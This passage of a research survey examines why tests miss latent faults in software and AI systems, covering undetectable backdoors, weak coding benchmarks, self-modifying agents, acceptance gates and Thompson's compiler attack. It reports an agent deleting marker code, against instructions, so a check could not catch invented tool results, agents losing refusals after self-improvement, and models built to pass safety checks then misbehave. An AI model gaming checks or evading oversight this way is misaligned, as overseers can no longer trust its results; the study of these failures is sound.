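The white-box form does offer that protection, but only for a few older and simpler kinds of model. One kind uses random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen wave functions that turn the data into a form a simple model can learn from. In this form of the theorem, the company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the same can be done with other popular training methods, so the theorem does not establish that a large language model can carry a backdoor of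 this kind.

Nobody has proved the cryptographic assumptions, although much of computer security depends on similar ones. The theorem also does not rule out defences other than detection. If the bank knows the training procedure, it could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company used them. It could also add random noise to each application, which can disable a backdoor if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are. Further training is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that black-box backdoors can survive it. Practical backdoor detectors may still catch attackers who leave recognisable traces.

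### Can an accident hide a fault this well?

None of these theorems shows that ordinary systems contain undetectable faults. Srivastava says that the bounds come from worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models have a hidden switch. The undetectable backdoors require a malicious trainer who holds a key.

When a fault arises by accident, nobody knows which input triggers it. If the trigger is one input in 2^64, and nothing makes that input more likely than any other, users are as unlikely to hit it as testers are. If a billion people each used the program a thousand times a day, the first failure would take about 50,000 years, on average, to appear. An accidental fault this well hidden does almost no harm unless something makes its trigger much more common in use than in tests.

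Some faults appear only after a system has run for a long time. Suppose a program counts its operations and fails when the count reaches 2^31, or about 2.1 billion. A tester who restarts the program before each test will never see the failure. Modelled as a finite-state machine, the program has a fault more than two billion steps deep, far beyond the reach of any complete test suite. But triggering it takes no special sequence of inputs, because every ordinary operation advances the count. A customer whose system performs 100 operations a second will reach the fault in about eight months. Gargantini notes that long input sequences are more likely to expose faults in extra states, and that empirical studies therefore favour methods that avoid resetting the machine.

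A fault can also go undetected because test conditions differ from real use. Srivastava's bound for random tests applies to accidental faults too, whenever a condition such as snow is rare in the tests but common on the road. Testing can find these faults if somebody thinks of the right condition to test, but a tester cannot work out an attacker's random key by thinking harder.

There is limited evidence about how deeply ordinary faults are hidden. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faults fall within the range that their tests cover. They describe an experiment in which Felix Hübner and colleagues inserted artificial bugs into software for an airbag controller and a speed monitor. Test suites from the W-method and a close relative caught significantly more of the bugs than random testing did, even when a bug fell outside the range that the suites were guaranteed to cover. This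 suggests that many faults are much easier to find than the worst case. But the experimenters made the bugs by systematically altering the software, so the result is weak evidence about faults that appear only after a long and unusual sequence of events.

Self-modification could make the remaining faults harder to find, even if nobody intends to hide them. Suppose an agent keeps only changes to its code that pass a fixed set of tests. It discards any change with a fault that the tests trigger, but may keep one with a fault that they miss. After a thousand changes, it still passes all the tests, so any faults it has acquired are ones that those tests cannot find.

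## What do tests miss in code written by machines?

Developers who accept machine-written code whenever it passes the tests run the same risk. On a leading coding benchmark, stronger tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed the original ones. On tasks chosen for their security risks, most of the working programs were open to attack.

### Stronger tests, lower scores

HumanEval, a benchmark from OpenAI, sets 164 short programming tasks and checks each answer with an average of 7.7 tests, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). With so few tests, many wrong answers can pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a program that generates extra test inputs, and used it to give HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. Models' pass rates fell by 13.6% to 15.3% on average, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models*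 (2023). A reduced set, with less than twice as many tests as HumanEval, worked almost as well as the full EvalPlus set, so the choice of inputs mattered much more than their number.

SWE-bench gives an agent a real problem report from an open-source project, and the agent writes a patch, or code change, to fix it. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote to check their own fix. Those tests may not be enough to separate correct patches from wrong ones among hundreds of other attempts. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong.

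In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched for weak tests more aggressively. Their system first generates tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests never run. A language model then writes patches that contain a subtle mistake but still pass, and the system adds tests to catch them. Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard and rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

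One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django passes the database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text, so it must first convert any password stored as a number. The original test used the password "secret", and 25 patches passed without making the conversion. Their fault would stay latent until somebody configured a numeric password.

It is debatable whether all such patches are wrong, since the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, did not mention numeric passwords. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, among audited problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Estimates of how common weak tests are vary widely. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers named weak tests as the most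 common problem for 9.4% of the tasks in a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, while Yu and colleagues could strengthen the tests for about half of the tasks they tried from that benchmark. Different standards probably explain part of the gap, since a test suite can be good enough for most purposes and still let one wrong patch through.

Agents also make changes nobody requested, and the tests for the requested change may not cover them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36.4% of the patches that were certainly wrong to faulty unrequested changes.

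Tests miss problems that people find when they read the patches. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each patch. According to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches. That figure is adjusted for strict reviewing, because the same maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had accepted. Some of their objections concerned style, so they found actual faults in fewer than half of the patches. The models had only one attempt at each task, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

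### How retrying turns failures into latent faults

Suppose that 60% of a model's attempts are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and 30% are wrong and fail them. If the model makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks, 70 attempts pass, and 10 of those contain a latent fault. If it retries each failed task until the tests pass, all 100 tasks eventually pass, but the number of solutions with a latent fault rises to about 14.

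Training can encourage code that passes tests but is wrong. Zhao, Wang and colleagues note in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) that some developers train coding models with test results as the reward. A wrong patch that passes the tests then gets the same reward as a correct one. Nobody has established how many of the faults in machine-written code come from this. An agent that can edit its own tests can pass even more easily by changing them.

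### Code that works and can be attacked

Users often leave security out of a request because they take it for granted. Functional tests check that a program does what the user wanted, but attackers look for other things they can make it do.

*BaxBench* (2025) tests whether programs written by models are both working and secure. Its 392 tasks ask for backends, the parts of applications that run on servers. After running functional tests, the researchers attacked the programs and could exploit about half of the working ones from 11 models. In a small rerun with 28 tasks, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports successful attacks on 9 of 26 working programs. When the model also received a set of security requirements, attacks succeeded on only 3 of 21. But because fewer programs worked, the number of working programs that withstood attack rose only from 17 to 18.

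Zhao and colleagues took 186 features from open-source projects. Each had once been written with a vulnerability that somebody later fixed. Agents had to write the features again from descriptions that did not mention security. The best combination, Claude 4 Sonnet running in a framework called SWE-agent, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but the code was secure for only 11.8%.

Newer models do only slightly better. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Six agents wrote working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for 25.1%. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and one Qwen model helped write the tests and was also tested, ranking in the middle of the group.

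In one task, the model Kimi-K3 had to write a service that imports files in YAML, a text format for data. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a fault that they exposed. Its code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The model had used the default YAML reader, which an attacker can abuse because it lets an uploaded file specify what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted reader and passed every test.

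The agents did best on weaknesses that careful programming prevents anyway. They produced working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where the defence is often a check that data fits in the space reserved for it. The figure was 0.7% for tasks where the program had to withhold certain information. The specification did not list the information to withhold, so the agent had to consider who would use the program and how someone might attack it.

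Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to every task, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. They reran four of the agents:

| Model | Working and secure without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The three models that improved substantially with the reminder must have been able to write safer code than they did without it. Most of the tasks still lacked a working and secure solution.

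These figures do not show that machines write less secure code than people. Zhao and colleagues selected features that a human programmer had got wrong, so the human score on the same tasks would be zero. Both benchmarks also concentrate on risky features, so their failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary code. Some of the faults were originally made by people. Security experts who examined 120 of the failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

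### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) provides evidence that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several versions of a program run and vote on each output. Like using a second program as an oracle, this method works best if the versions fail independently.

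Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same program specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs. Their oracle was a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

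The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. That is within the 1.5% limit that the rule of three gives for 200 clean tests. To see how often the programs should have failed together, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

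If the programs fail independently, their individual failure rates determine the probability P₀ that none fails on a given input and the probability P₁ that exactly one fails. The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured rates, this predicts about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

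About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can differ when a computer rounds its numbers. Other students, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the second failed only on inputs where the first failed too. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

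They suggested that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, programs that have passed their tests are especially likely to have the same remaining faults.

The experiment covered one problem, the programs were at most 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming disputed it, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a partial replication by Hatton did not find that versions fail independently either, though Hatton showed that using several versions can still make a system more reliable.

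### When a model checks its own code

The six agents that Wu and colleagues tested also tended to fail on the same tasks. All six failed to produce working, secure code on 252 of the 450 tasks, compared with about 107 expected if their results had been independent. At least one agent succeeded on each of the other 198, whereas the best single agent succeeded on 113. A second model could therefore catch some of the first one's faults, as Wu and colleagues suggest, provided that it identifies the better solution.

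The benefit may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that the models often chose the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

A model that writes both the code and the tests loses even this partial independence. If its code renews a subscription that started on 29 February 2028 on 29 February 2029, a date that doesn't exist, its test may expect that same date. The test then triggers the fault but doesn't detect it, because the expected result contains the same error.

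Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared tests that models wrote after producing faulty code with tests they wrote independently. The tests written after the code repeated its mistakes and had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than that of the independent tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models saw buggy code, only 2.98% of the tests they wrote failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Many others passed on the buggy code and failed on the corrected version.

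Giving models better inputs does not solve the problem. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received inputs known to trigger the faults and a description of the intended behaviour. The models' tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults.

In contrast, *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that model-written tests detected 69% of 29 real bugs in Python programs, while the existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. The comparison favours the models because they received relevant context from the project and wrote their tests for a developer fixing a bug. The human tests were general-purpose, and bugs that such tests catch early seldom enter a project's history. The result still shows that a model can write useful tests when it has good information about what the code should do.

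### Twice the output and no more reverts

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, rose from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer per month, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly, although it might be expected to rise if machine-written code contains so many faults.

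This is good evidence that AI-written changes did not introduce many obvious faults. If they had often broken the product within days, engineers would probably have undone more of them. He and colleagues also found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

A revert happens only after somebody notices a failure, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change. Engineers often write a fix instead. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

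People also reviewed the code less closely. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline across 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers there were leaving about a third as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024.

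Many faults also need more time to appear. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers. A fault that affects each customer once in 50 years will cause its first failure after about 18 days, on average, and may well lead to a revert. A fault that affects each customer once in 5,000 years, like a third of those in Adams's IBM data, will take about five years. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of that code had been in use for less than six months when the study ended. A vulnerability like the one in Kimi-K3's import service can stay hidden even longer, because it may cause no failure until an attacker uploads the right file.

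## Does a test result still hold after the system changes itself?

After a system changes itself, an earlier test result is unreliable until somebody tests the system again, because ordinary work can make a self-modifying agent behave quite differently. Retesting every new version helps, but an agent that keeps whatever scores well will also keep some changes that only look like improvements. A version can also pass a fault to its successor in a form that nobody will find by reading the source code or the training data.

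### How agents drift away from their test results

Shao and colleagues measured the safety of several agents before and after a period of self-improvement. They found harmful changes, which they call "misevolution", in all four parts of an agent that they studied: memory, weights, tools and workflow.

The memory experiment used SE-Agent, the coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts. At the start it refused 99.4% of the requests in RedCode-Gen, a benchmark that asks for harmful programs. It then spent three rounds fixing bugs from SWE-bench Verified and saving strategies. With those strategies in its context, it refused only 54.4% of the requests, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had changed the model's weights or tried to corrupt the agent. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat the strategies as references rather than rules,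 the refusal rate recovered to only 66.9%.

A test result can go out of date gradually or suddenly. Shao and colleagues saw a gradual change in a model trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. They checked the model's safety every ten steps for 200 steps, and the score fell steadily. A simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory stayed safe for about 50 rounds, but its safety collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. Each check used only ten test queries, so the experiment is weak evidence about how common such sudden changes are. But a tester who checked this agent at round 50 and again at round 100 would have relied on an outdated result for about 40 rounds.

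The experiment on tools used 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task, a harmless request leads the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. In the second, the agent reuses the tool where it could do damage, such as on an archive built to write files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. The tool was faulty in 34.5% of cases. In another 31% of cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check, which no test of the tool alone would have found. These rates do not apply to tools in general, because each pair targeted a known type of vulnerability.

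Changes to the workflow can be just as hard to judge by inspection. AFlow, which searches among possible workflows, spent 20 rounds improving an agent's score on ordinary programming tasks. The winning workflow made three independent attempts at each task and then chose among them. With this seemingly harmless change, the agent's refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The choosing step tended to prefer more detailed answers, which could be more dangerous when the request was for malicious code.

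All these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may hold up better. The before-and-after comparison is still informative because, in each case, a test at the start would have overstated how well the agent would do once it had changed itself in use.

### Small risks add up, and selection makes them worse

Suppose developers do retest the agent after every edit, and each edit still has a 0.1% chance of adding a fault that the tests miss. If the edits are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 edits has added such a fault is

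1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

To hold that figure to 5%, the tests would have to let a fault through only once in about 20,000 edits.

The way the agent chooses its edits adds to the problem. Suppose it tries 10,000 edits, of which 1% are real improvements, and the tests pass 95% of the real improvements and 5% of the rest. The agent then keeps 95 edits that help and 495 that do not, so only 16% of the kept edits are real improvements. This proportion falls as good edits become rarer, to less than 2% if one edit in 1,000 helps. Many of the other kept edits may be harmless, but each could introduce a new fault without improving the system.

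Picking the highest of many scores similarly exaggerates progress, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If an agent that solves half of all tasks tries 20 edits that make no difference, and scores each on its own random set of 100 tasks, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average by luck alone.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own source code and is judged by its score on coding tasks, instead of by the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. After 80 rounds of self-editing, the best agent solved 38% of a 50-task sample from the Polyglot benchmark, up from 14%. On the full benchmark it solved 30.7%, while the starting agent's score barely changed, at 14.2%. The improvement was real, but the small sample overstated it, as one would expect when an agent is selected for doing well on that sample. Another agent,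 which had evolved on SWE-bench alone, solved 28.9% of Polyglot, so much of what these agents gained carried over to tasks that weren't used to select them.

In a second experiment with the same system, an agent passed a test without fixing the fault. The underlying model sometimes wrote out the results of using a tool, such as a list of passing tests, when it had not run the tool. To catch this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code insert markers whenever it really used a tool. A separate check searched the model's own text for copies of those markers, which would mean that it was imitating tool use. When they set the system to work on the problem, one descendant reached a perfect score after only two edits. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check could not detect that the model was still inventing results.

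Anyone who read the edit could see the cheating, but it earned the same score as a real solution. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible. A test used to guide thousands of edits therefore has to withstand what amounts to a search for its weaknesses, even if no single edit is meant to exploit them.

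### Rules for accepting an edit

The usual rule is to keep an edit if it raises the average score on a set of validation tasks. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied this rule in agents that edit a written guide to their own work. The average can rise even when the agent loses abilities it already had. Accepted edits caused agents to fail between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks they could previously solve, depending on the benchmark.

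One way to check whether an edit helped is to run the old and new versions on the same tasks and look only at the tasks where the results differ. If the edit has no effect, each of these tasks is as likely to be a win for the new version as a loss. Five wins and three losses is therefore weak evidence, because at least five wins in eight would happen by luck 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses would happen by luck only 0.4% of the time. The developer can also count each loss as two, so that an edit passes only if there is convincing evidence that the new version wins more than two-thirds of the disagreements. In trials with four models and five benchmarks, edits accepted under this rule broke fewer solved tasks than those accepted under the usual one in 19 of the 20 combinations, and the rule gave the best final score in all 20.

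Wang and colleagues apply the same threshold to every edit, however, so mistaken acceptances still add up over a long run. The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deals with this by giving the agent an error budget for its whole life. Before the k-th test of an edit, it sets aside part of the budget for that test. If the total budget is δ, one possible schedule is

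α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

where α_k is the largest acceptable chance of keeping the k-th edit if it is not an improvement. These amounts never add up to more than δ, however many edits the agent tries. The chance of making at least one mistake cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the chance of ever accepting an edit that does not help is at most δ. The edits need not be independent of each other.

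The gate, the part of the system that accepts or rejects edits, treats the evidence for each edit as a bet with a starting stake of 1. For each fresh task, it runs both versions and multiplies the stake by 1 + λX, where X is the new version's score minus the old one's, and λ is a fraction fixed in advance. The gate accepts the edit if the stake reaches 1/α_k, where α_k is the kth edit's share of the error budget. If the edit is no better than the current version, the stake does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 1/α_k is at most α_k. This limit holds even if the gate checks the stake after every task. With a budget of 5%, the stake must reach 40 for the first edit, 2,200 for the tenth and 202,000 for the hundredth.

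These rising thresholds are less expensive than they look. Wu and colleagues also give a simpler test with a fixed number of tasks, and a formula for how many are enough:

n > (2/μ²) (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true gain from the edit and β is the chance of wrongly rejecting it. With β at 5%, an edit that raises the success rate by ten percentage points needs about 2,700 paired tests if it is the first edit and about 5,500 if it is the hundredth. The size of the gain affects the number of tests much more. An edit that raises the success rate by one point needs a hundred times as many, and as an agent improves, most of the remaining gains are likely to be small.

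In one simulation, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one edit that did not help when the gate relied on a short screening test. With the error budget, none of 2,000 runs did, but the gate needed nine times as many evaluations. A fixed 5% threshold for each edit also accepted no such edits, and it needed fewer evaluations than the budget. In four other simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were edits with no effect, and the agents finished with lower scores because the gate also rejected real improvements.

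A strict budget can stop progress. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several gates on two models and three benchmarks. Each run lasted 30 rounds and had only 200 validation tasks. The table shows their average results. PACE tests each edit separately, with no budget across edits. TRUST is the gate Gao and colleagues propose.

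| Rule for keeping an edit | Accepted edits that were not improvements | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, first version | No edits accepted | 0 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, second version | None of the three accepted | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 points |

TRUST limits the proportion of accepted edits that are bad, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of accepting even one bad edit. Under TRUST, each acceptance therefore allows the agent some later mistakes. A language model also reads each proposed edit and can assign more of the error budget to those that look promising. The guarantee holds even if the model judges an edit wrongly, because the model only divides up a fixed total.

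Agents using the simplest rule finished barely a point behind TRUST, even though almost half the edits it accepted were useless or harmful. A developer who cares only about the final score could reasonably use this rule. For finding latent faults, the middle column matters more, because every unnecessary edit is another chance to introduce a fault.

The proven guarantee for TRUST is also much weaker than its measured results. With the settings in this experiment, the guarantee is that on average no more than 30% of accepted edits will lower the true score by ten points or more. An edit that lowers it by five points does not count against that limit, and several such edits in a row could do serious damage. Wu and colleagues note that Jean Feng and colleagues studied this problem in 2021, in medical software that changes after approval. Feng's group used the term bio-creep for the losses that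 accumulate when each new version is slightly worse than the one before.

A gate that insists on ruling out such losses runs into a different difficulty. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse a rule that accepts an edit only if its gains on failed tasks clearly outweigh the most it could have lost on the tasks the agent already handles. If the rule tolerates an average change of δ on those tasks, and ε covers the errors in measurement, it cannot approve any further improvement once the agent's expected score J reaches

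J = 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

where Z is the agent's failure rate. For an agent that simply passes or fails each task, a tolerance of five points and an error of three points put the ceiling at about 92%. Better edits may exist above it, but this rule cannot recognise them. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each edit's actual losses raises the ceiling, though the cost of testing can still climb as the remaining gains shrink.

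### What the gates take for granted

The guarantees depend on fresh evidence, because an agent's score on a validation task is likely to be too high if it has already learned from that task. Wu and colleagues therefore freeze the edited version before sampling new tests. TRUST reuses its 200 tasks and subtracts a correction for the overlap, but Gao and colleagues have no method for determining the right correction from the data.

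The agent must also be unable to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the budget it has used. Wu and colleagues state this condition explicitly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's markers did not meet it because the agent could edit the code that wrote them, and more careful statistics would not have made that test reliable.

Another assumption is that the tasks stay the same. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that a self-modifying agent influences the data that later tests will use to judge it. For example, a customer-service agent that becomes generous with refunds may attract more customers who want one. The known theorems mostly assume that the agent has no such influence. Sengupta says nobody has proved that they hold when it does, and he leaves the question open. He proposes a gate for such agents but left it out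 of his live trials on coding tasks because it took too long to run.

Even if every assumption holds, these gates accept or reject an edit based on its average score on the test's tasks. Suppose an edit improves a subscription service's everyday work but also introduces the leap-year fault. If the benefits outweigh one wrong renewal date in 1,461, the edit raises the average score, and a perfect gate would accept it. The error budget limits how often the agent is wrong about its average performance, but it doesn't limit the number of latent faults.

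### Edits that are safe alone and unsafe together

Edits that a gate approves one at a time can still combine to make an agent dangerous. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which members of a certain group may use any bank account that the agent knows about. One edit adds Bob to the group, and another saves the details of a new account in memory. Either edit alone is harmless, but together they let Bob use the new account.

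To see how often this happens, they took edits from established self-improvement methods, none designed by an attacker, and combined them in a single agent. For each pair of edits, they tested the agent with neither edit, with each one alone, and with both. They kept only the pairs for which the agent was safe in the first three tests and could still do its job with either edit alone. In a set of banking tasks, 22 of the 157 remaining pairs (14%) were unsafe together. In a much broader set of tasks, where many edits had little to do with each other, the figure was 19 of 1,243 (1.5%).

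Testing every pair would not be enough either. In the banking tasks, 15 of 138 sets of three edits were unsafe even though each edit and each pair within them had passed. The number of combinations also grows quickly. An agent with 100 items in each of its memory, instructions and tools has about a million ways to combine items from different parts, and each new item adds about 10,000 more.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore moved part of the checking to the moment of use. Their monitor keeps a map of which items could interact dangerously, and checks any action that would involve such a combination before the agent takes it. It checked between 20% and 34% of actions, and at most 1.3% of the eligible combinations still led to a failure. Drawing the map requires reading the agent's components, so the method goes beyond behavioural testing. It can also miss interactions that the map leaves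 out.

### A fault that survives in no source code

In every case so far, somebody who knew where to look could have found the fault in the agent's code or memory. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, used his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* to describe a fault that leaves no such trace.

The example depends on compilers, the programs that turn source code, which people can read, into binary code, which a machine runs. A compiler for the language C is usually written in C itself, so each new version has to pass through an older one. Thompson's attack proceeds in stages:

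1. He adds a few lines to the compiler's source code, so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it inserts a secret password that opens any account.
2. He adds a second set of lines, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both sets of lines into the result.
3. He compiles this altered source once and installs the binary as the official compiler.
4. He deletes both sets of lines from the source code.

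The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, and anyone may inspect it. But people have to compile the new compiler with the installed binary, which puts both alterations back. Every later version inherits the fault in the same way.

Behavioural tests are unlikely to detect a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the login program. The compiler handles other programs correctly, and the login program rejects every wrong password except one, which the tester would have to guess.

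David A. Wheeler developed a practical reply, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral thesis. It requires a second compiler of independent origin. The tester uses this second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's clean source code. The resulting compiler should do what the source code specifies, although its binary will differ from the suspect's because another compiler produced it. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect is unaltered, the output should match the suspect's binary bit for bit, because both come from compilers that follow the same source code. A hidden alteration would show up as a difference.

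The second compiler may have faults of its own, as long as they do not affect this compilation in the same way as the suspect compiler's. Compiling must also be repeatable, so that the same input always gives the same binary. Wheeler used the method to confirm that a binary of GCC, a widely used C compiler, matched its source, and to expose a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler from earlier work by Wolfgang Goerigk. A match shows only that the binary does what the source specifies. If the source contains an ordinary mistake, both compilers will reproduce it.

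The same danger exists when an AI system writes the tools that build its successor. Wheeler's reply still works for ordinary software, but it does not carry over easily to a trained model. Two developers who train a model with different teachers will not end up with identical weights even if both are honest, so they cannot check the models by comparing them bit for bit. Comparing the models' behaviour instead is still behavioural testing, with the risk that both models share the same blind spots.

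### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data may pass a fault from one model to another even when nothing in the data refers to the fault. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls, then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the second model chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In another experiment, a model with broadly harmful behaviour passed that behaviour on through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

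Gisler and colleagues tried the same thing with ordinary sentences. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased 1,000 statements unrelated to animals, and a second model rated each paraphrase for accuracy. A student trained on the paraphrases that passed chose dolphins 19 points more often than a student whose teacher had no preferred animal. The effect was almost as strong, at 18 points, when all the sentences were insults to dolphins. Eagles gained 11 points with the unrelated sentences and 13 with the insults. Wolves and elephants gained only two or three points, and owls showed no clear effect. A developer who read the training sentences would have had no reason to expect the student to prefer dolphins.

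Researchers disagree about how far this applies to real systems. Gisler and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on training with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In two openly available models, they found that a trait passed on best when the added set was of medium size. The effect faded when the set was very small or very large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They did not find the effect in a third model, Llama 3.1.

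If that holds generally, developers who retrain a whole model face much less risk from this route. The question is still open for the GPT models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. With LoRA, Nief and colleagues found that the inherited trait usually appeared only when the student received the same standing instructions as in training. One student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals under the instructions it had trained with, and in less than 1% under its usual ones. Nief and colleagues regard this as a sign that the effect is fragile, and it is fragile as a way of passing on traits. But the instructions also act as a trigger, so a test that uses different ones would usually miss the trait.

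Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each set of training data and testing that model directly. This can help only if the tests reveal that model's fault. A clean result also may not hold after the last steps before release. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) built models that pass safety checks but misbehave once a user compresses them or merges them with another model, both of which are routine.

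## Why do some faults appear only after release?

A system can pass its tests and still fail in use, even if it hasn't changed. Users may supply inputs that the tests didn't include, or use the system so heavily that rare faults appear. State may build up over long runs, conditions may differ from those in testing, or the system may cause a kind of harm that nobody measured.

In most of the best-documented cases, a test could have exposed the fault. This is easier to see afterwards, when investigators know the trigger. The original testers would have had to pick it out from many other conditions that might have mattered.

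### Inputs that the tests did not contain

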